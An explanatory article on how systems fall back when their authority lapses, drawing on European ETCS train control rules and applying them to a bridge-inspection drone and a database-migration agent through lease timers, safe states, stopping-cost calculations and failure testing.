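A person may take minutes to answer a reauthorisation request, and the system has to do something in the meantime. Many real systems therefore use several fallbacks in sequence. European railways do this under published rules for each step.

### How a train gets and loses permission

In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on board each train monitors its speed and brakes if the driver goes too fast. On lines with ETCS Level 2, a control centre called a radio block centre sends each train a movement authority by radio. This permits the train to run as far as a stated location, called the end of authority.

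A movement authority can lapse in all three of the usual ways, and ETCS has a separate mechanism for each:

- Expiry: a section of track within the authority can have a time limit. According to ERA's *Section timer*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, the section is no longer available when its timer reaches a set value, and the authority becomes shorter.
- Revocation: the signaller can ask the train to accept a nearer end of authority. ERA (2015) calls this co-operative shortening. The train accepts only if it can stop in time, and otherwise keeps its old authority. In an emergency, the signaller can send a stop order that brakes the train with full force.
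- Silence: a setting called T_NVCONTACT limits how long a train may go without a safe message from the control centre. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the maximum time, in seconds, before the train reacts. Another setting, M_NVCONTACT, determines the reaction.

Each country chooses its own values. In Germany, DB Netz (2022), which ran most of the country's track, set the limit at 40 seconds. Swedish tests use 60 seconds. At 200 km/h, a train covers 2.2 km in 40 seconds and 3.3 km in 60.

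In the German list, this time runs from when the control centre created the last message the train received, not from when the message arrived, so a message that spends 10 seconds in transit gives the train only 30 more seconds. The drone counts its lease from when it sent its request for a similar reason.

The *Degraded situations (DEG)* chapter of ERA's *Generic ETCS Driver’s Handbook* (second version presented in March 2026) lists three possible reactions to radio silence. The train can trip, applying its emergency brake until it stops. It can use the gentler service brake, which is Germany's choice. Or it can do nothing and continue to its end of authority, much as a network switch keeps its last settings. The time limit on silence doesn't apply in a known radio hole, a stretch of line without coverage.

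### When the radio fails

The Swedish Transport Administration's *Swedish Trackside* (2023), a test specification, describes what should happen when testers cut the radio link of a moving train:

| Time after the cut | What happens | Fallback in use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The control centre alerts the dispatcher. | The train continues within its movement authority. |
| 45 seconds | The driver's display shows that the connection is down. | The train continues within its movement authority. |
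| 60 seconds | The onboard computer applies the service brake. | The train moves to a local safe state. |
| At standstill | The computer cuts the authority back to the front of the train. | The train holds its safe state. |
| Up to 5 minutes | The train tries to reconnect and get a new authority. | The train defers to the control plane. |
| After 5 minutes | The session ends, and the train has to register again. | The driver may need the signaller's permission to move. |

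During the first minute, the train follows its last instruction within limits, because the onboard computer still stops it at the end of authority, the farthest point it has permission to reach. No other train should have permission to use the track up to that point. The main danger is a hazard the train can't detect or be warned about, such as a landslide ahead.

If the train brakes at a steady 0.5 m/s² from 200 km/h, it needs another 111 seconds and 3.1 km to stop, so it may travel 6.4 km after the last message.

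How a train regains its authority depends on how long the connection is lost. After a cut of about 30 seconds, the control centre sends a new authority and the train never brakes. If the train has stopped but reconnects within five minutes, it reports that it has deleted its description of the track ahead. The control centre then sends an authority that ends at the same point as before. After five minutes, the train has to open a new session and the driver presses a Start button. If the button isn't available, the driver has to use the override procedure.

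### Passing the end of authority

If the train has stopped and no new authority arrives, only the signaller can let it move. The procedure in ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, together with the signaller's checks from ERA's earlier rules, has four steps:

1. The signaller checks that the route meets all the conditions for a train and looks for speed restrictions.
2. The signaller gives the driver a formal order, European Instruction 1, for that particular end of authority.
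3. The driver checks the speed limit and selects override. The button works only if the train is below a set speed.
4. The driver passes the end of authority and takes full responsibility for driving.

The override ends after a set time or distance, when the train passes the old end of authority, or when a new authority or a stop order arrives. On DB Netz's Level 2 lines, the override is limited to 40 km/h, 400 m and 255 seconds. A train at 40 km/h covers 400 m in 36 seconds, so the time limit mainly affects a driver who selects override and then waits. The permission is like a one-use approval for a software agent, since it covers one action and soon expires.

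ETCS can keep checking the train after the override. In one Swedish Transport Administration test, the control centre tells the train how far it may go and sends it a list of the balises (track-mounted transponders) on its route. A wrongly set point then diverts the train onto another track. When the train reads a balise that isn't on the list, it applies its emergency brake. But the list arrives by radio, so a train that needs the override because its radio has failed may not have this protection.

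The human procedure also has a fallback. After a trip, the signaller normally gives the driver an order and the driver presses Start. If a "Communication error" message appears at any step, they switch to a different order, the one for passing an end of authority, which doesn't need the data link. They still need to speak to each other, but many railways carry voice calls and signalling data over the same radio network, so one outage can remove both.

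### Slowing trains instead of tripping them

Sometimes a signaller has to restrict many trains at once, for example when a caller reports people on the track but doesn't know exactly where. *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, proposes lowering the permitted speed of all trains in the area instead of tripping them.

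The signaller draws the area on a screen and chooses a target speed, which is zero by default. Each train in or approaching the area receives a new authority and a message that tells the driver to brake. If the driver is too slow, the onboard computer brakes but doesn't trip the train. A train that leaves the area returns to its original speed limit.

Europe's Rail argues that tripping all the trains would add little safety, since most of them may never come near the danger. Tripping would also wear their brakes, might damage heavy freight trains, and would make restarting slower. A driver who keeps control can avoid stopping in an unsuitable place, especially if the target speed is above zero.

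The proposal is an interim document from April 2026 and contains no final decision. Safety reviewers objected that drawing an area takes time in an emergency, so areas prepared beforehand might be quicker and less error-prone. They also questioned whether the slower speeds duplicate an existing function. The proposal leaves open what to do where trains shouldn't stop and how to reach trains running without a movement authority. The signaller may have to call those drivers one by one.

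One reviewer pointed out that a radio disturbance could leave the control centre without confirmation that a train had received its new limit. If the radio has failed completely, the silence timer brakes a train under the Swedish settings within a minute, but a train set to "no reaction" continues into the area.

### When to stop

A system waiting for authority has to choose when to move from one fallback to the next. Suppose continuing causes a loss of c a minute, while stopping causes a loss of K once and then s a minute until work resumes. If the expected wait is W minutes, the average loss is cW from continuing throughout and K + sW from stopping at once. Stopping at once therefore causes a smaller average loss when W(c − s) is greater than K.

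Suppose c is £5 per minute, s is £1 per minute and K is £20. For an expected wait of 3 minutes, continuing costs £15 and stopping costs £23, so the system should continue. For 10 minutes, continuing costs £50 and stopping costs £30, so it should stop. The two choices cost the same at 5 minutes.

A cheaper way of stopping is worth using sooner. If a gentler stop reduced K to £8, the break-even point would fall to 2 minutes. If c is less than s, as with an airliner, which can't safely stop in the air, stopping is never worthwhile under this rule.

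Often nobody knows how long the wait will be. In that case, the system can continue until (c − s)t = K and then stop, which is after 5 minutes in this example. The table shows the cost for different waits:

| Actual wait | Continue throughout | Stop at once | Continue for 5 minutes, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | £15 | £23 | £15 |
| Just over 5 minutes | £25 | £25 | £45 |
| 10 minutes | £50 | £30 | £50 |
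| 60 minutes | £300 | £80 | £100 |

This policy never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. If the wait ends before the switch, the system has made the best choice. If the wait lasts longer, the best choice would have been to stop at once, which would have cost K + sW. The policy costs (c − s)t more than that because of the time before the switch, and (c − s)t equals K. The total is therefore 2K + sW, which can't be more than twice K + sW. With these figures, the worst case is £45 instead of £25, or 1.8 times as much.

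Mathematicians study this as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them. In *Ski rental with two general options* (2008), the skier still pays a reduced rent after buying, and this rent corresponds to s. Choosing the moment at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the worst expected ratio to about 1.58, but people near a drone or train could not then predict when it would stop.

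The average wait can also be misleading. Suppose 90% of waits last 1 minute and 10% last an hour, for an average of 6.9 minutes. Continuing throughout costs £34.50 on average, and stopping at once costs £26.90. But continuing for 1 minute, then stopping if the wait isn't over, costs £12.90. An operator with records of past outages can therefore set a better timer than one who knows only the average.

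### What the stopping rule leaves out

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily and that someone can put it right later. That isn't true of publishing a confidential file, so the operator should forbid irreversible actions first and use the rule only to choose among the rest.

The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. The people under the bridge gain nothing from the drone's photographs and never agreed to the risk. An operator who counts only the company's own losses will set c too low. Even with an accurate value of c, the operator isn't entitled to expose those people to danger, so a regulator may need to limit how long a system may continue.

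After a revocation, the system must not continue, so it has to go to its safe state even if it expects a new grant in ten seconds.

### A state machine for the drone

Engineers can write a sequence of fallbacks as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The bridge-inspection drone has ten-minute leases and may continue for a short time after one expires:

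| State | What the drone may do | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | Photograph the bridge, and request renewal from 7 minutes into each lease | The lease expires for the first time on this flight | Bounded work |
| Inspecting | As above | The lease expires again | Returning |
| Bounded work | Photograph within 60 m of the bridge, and keep requesting renewal | A new lease arrives | Inspecting |
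| Bounded work | As above | 4 minutes pass | Returning |
| Returning | Fly home and land | The motors stop | Grounded |
| Emergency landing | Land on the nearest clear ground | The motors stop | Grounded |
| Grounded | Report its position and battery level | The operator approves, a new lease arrives and all checks succeed | Inspecting |

Three events take priority over the table. If the drone can no longer determine its position, it makes an emergency landing from any state in the air. Otherwise, it returns home if its authority is revoked or its battery falls to 25%, which leaves 20% after landing.

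The drone gets only one period of bounded work per flight, so an unreliable link can't keep extending the work. For the same reason, the drone continues home even if a renewal arrives on the way. After it lands, the operator decides whether a second trip is worthwhile.

When its lease expires, the drone does only bounded work while it sends requests to the control plane, then moves to a local safe state. It contacts a human operator only once it is on the ground, so the operator can take an hour to answer without the drone draining its battery in flight.

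### A state machine for the record migration

The stopping rule can set how long the agent moving customer records may keep its database locked while it waits.

Blocked orders cost £50 a minute. Suppose releasing the lock and later taking it back blocks orders for a total of half a minute, which costs £25. Recopying the records that customers change in the meantime costs only a few pence a minute. The agent should therefore hold the lock for at most 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 minutes while it waits for a renewal.

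| State | What the agent may do | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy batches while holding the lock | 12 seconds of the lease remain without a renewal | Holding |
| Holding | Finish the current batch, keep the lock and request renewal | A new lease arrives | Copying |
| Holding | As above | 30 seconds pass | Releasing |
| Releasing | Mark the new database incomplete, confirm that orders use the old one, record the last batch and release the lock | The lock is free | Stopped |
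| Stopped | Ask the operator, then the deputy after 30 minutes | Someone entitled to approve does so and a new lease starts | Resuming |
| Resuming | Take the lock, recopy changed records, copy one batch and compare a sample | The sample matches | Copying |
| Resuming | As above | The sample doesn't match | Releasing |

A batch takes 6 seconds, so the agent normally finishes writing before its lease expires. It may keep the lock for 18 seconds after expiry. The operator has to allow for those 18 seconds in the grant, plus the few seconds needed to release the lock.

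After a revocation, the database undoes any unfinished batch, and the agent skips the Holding state and goes to Releasing. It can resume only after the owner has dealt with the reason for the revocation and issued a new grant.

The Stopped state has no time limit because the old database is complete and the company can take orders. Resuming needs a time limit in case the agent crashes, so the lock should expire after about a minute.

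### The five fallbacks compared

The trains, the drone and the migration agent use different sequences because each fallback needs different preparation:

| Fallback | What it needs in advance | Where it suits | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on the last valid instruction | A complete instruction with its own end, and agreement that silence means "continue" | Stopping is dangerous and others rely on the system to be predictable | The instruction is out of date, or someone has withdrawn it |
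| Continue within a bounded envelope | Limits on place, time, actions and totals, and a gate that enforces them | A little more work has a useful result and an acceptable worst case | The limits are in the wrong place, or small permitted steps add up |
| Move to a local safe state | A state the system can reach and hold, and permission to get there | Stopping is cheap and endangers nobody | The state protects the machine but endangers other people |
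| Defer to a control plane | Spare controllers, and a rule for when none is reachable | Many systems need quick, consistent decisions | The outage that caused the lapse also blocks the answer |
| Ask a human to reauthorise | A named approver and deputy, a clear request and enough staff | A rare decision has serious or unforeseen consequences | Nobody answers in time, or someone approves without reading |

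The first three fallbacks work without an outside link, but the last two need a reply from a person or another system. A designer can therefore have the system start one of the first three while it requests new authority, as the drone does. If no reply comes, the sequence should end in a local safe state, because the system can't hold any of the other four while it waits.

### Failures between layers

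A fallback can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with another. One cause is a deadlock, in which two layers each wait for the other. Suppose the migration agent keeps its lock until the operator approves more work. The operator presses "Approve", but the approval program has to record the decision in the same database, and the lock blocks it. The agent is then waiting for an approval that can't be recorded until it releases the lock.

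Designers can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each waiting component to whatever it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, at least one wait in it needs a deadline, followed by an action that depends on nothing else in the loop. In the migration, the 30-second limit on the Holding state provides this deadline.

Timers can also run out in the wrong order. Suppose a backup controller takes five minutes to start issuing leases, and the drone's bounded work lasts four. Both settings look reasonable separately, but a drone whose lease has just expired will always leave before the backup can issue a new one.

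It is more dangerous if the authoriser's timer runs out too soon. In another Swedish Transport Administration test, a train's onboard computer fails while the train is moving at 80 km/h or more. The dispatcher tries to release the route, which would make the track under the train available to other trains, and the system has to refuse. After three minutes it may allow the release, although some versions also require the dispatcher to deregister the train by hand.

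Suppose a railway applied the same three minutes to a train that had lost its radio. If the train continued at 200 km/h for 60 seconds after its last message and then braked at 0.5 m/s², it would stop after 171 seconds, 9 seconds before the dispatcher could release the track. At 250 km/h it would need 199 seconds, so the dispatcher could release the track while the train was still moving. Detectors on the track would normally prevent this, but someone allocating airspace to drones may have no such detectors.

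Two fallbacks may require conflicting actions. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate safety monitor on each drone. The monitor sends the drone back to base if heartbeats stop for too long, and makes it land if satellite positioning becomes too inaccurate. A jammer could cause both failures at once. Landing then has to take priority, because the drone can't reliably fly back to base without accurate positioning.

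An earlier fallback can also use up what a later one needs. The drone can safely spend 4 minutes on bounded work, or 8 minutes hovering while it waits for an answer. If separate teams design these two fallbacks and the drone uses both, it spends 12 minutes at the bridge and has 5% of its battery left, just enough to fly home and land with none remaining. The fallbacks therefore have to share one battery limit.

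Gaps are also likely where one authoriser hands over to another. A train crossing between two radio block centres may be connected to both. The Swedish Transport Administration's specification dates from 2014, but a test for losing contact with both centres during the handover was added only in 2022. A drone that flies from one operator's area to another's needs a similar test.

### Cutting the link on purpose

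Testers have to interrupt a working system to find these failures. The Swedish railway tests cut the connection for periods shorter and longer than each timer. A cut of about 30 seconds should not make the train brake, while one longer than 60 seconds should. A cut of more than five minutes ends the session, so the train has to register again.

Where the connection breaks also matters. The driver gets the warning at 45 seconds only if the break is on the train's side, where the onboard computer can detect it directly. If the break is elsewhere, the brakes come on without warning the driver. Similarly, a team that always tests by unplugging the drone's radio could miss what happens when the base station fails.

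Testers also need to check what happens when the link comes back. In one Swedish Transport Administration test, the driver changes the recorded length of a stationary train while the radio is down. The onboard computer should keep sending the new length until the control centre acknowledges it. For the migration agent, testers could change customer records while its link is down and check that the agent recopies them before it continues.

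The drone's state machine has five states. In each one, testers could block messages to the drone, messages from it, or both, for slightly less and slightly more than the relevant time limit. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 tests. Testers would need more tests to cover a second fault during the first, such as a revocation sent while the link is down or a restart during bounded work.

Testing should start in a simulator or on a copy of the database with invented customers. Later tests can use a real drone over empty ground, with a second way to end the flight. Any test of a fallback needs a backup in case it goes wrong, as when NASA lost contact with STEREO Behind after deliberately letting the spacecraft's command-loss timer run out.

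Passing every test doesn't prove that failures are rare. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, even if the tests are independent and represent real conditions. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that their safety monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults to meet its target for uncontrolled crashes. Their design is conceptual and hasn't been flight-tested. To support the 99.91% figure by testing alone, the monitor would have to catch about 3,300 deliberately introduced faults in a row. A simulator can run that many tests, but only with faults that its designers thought to include.
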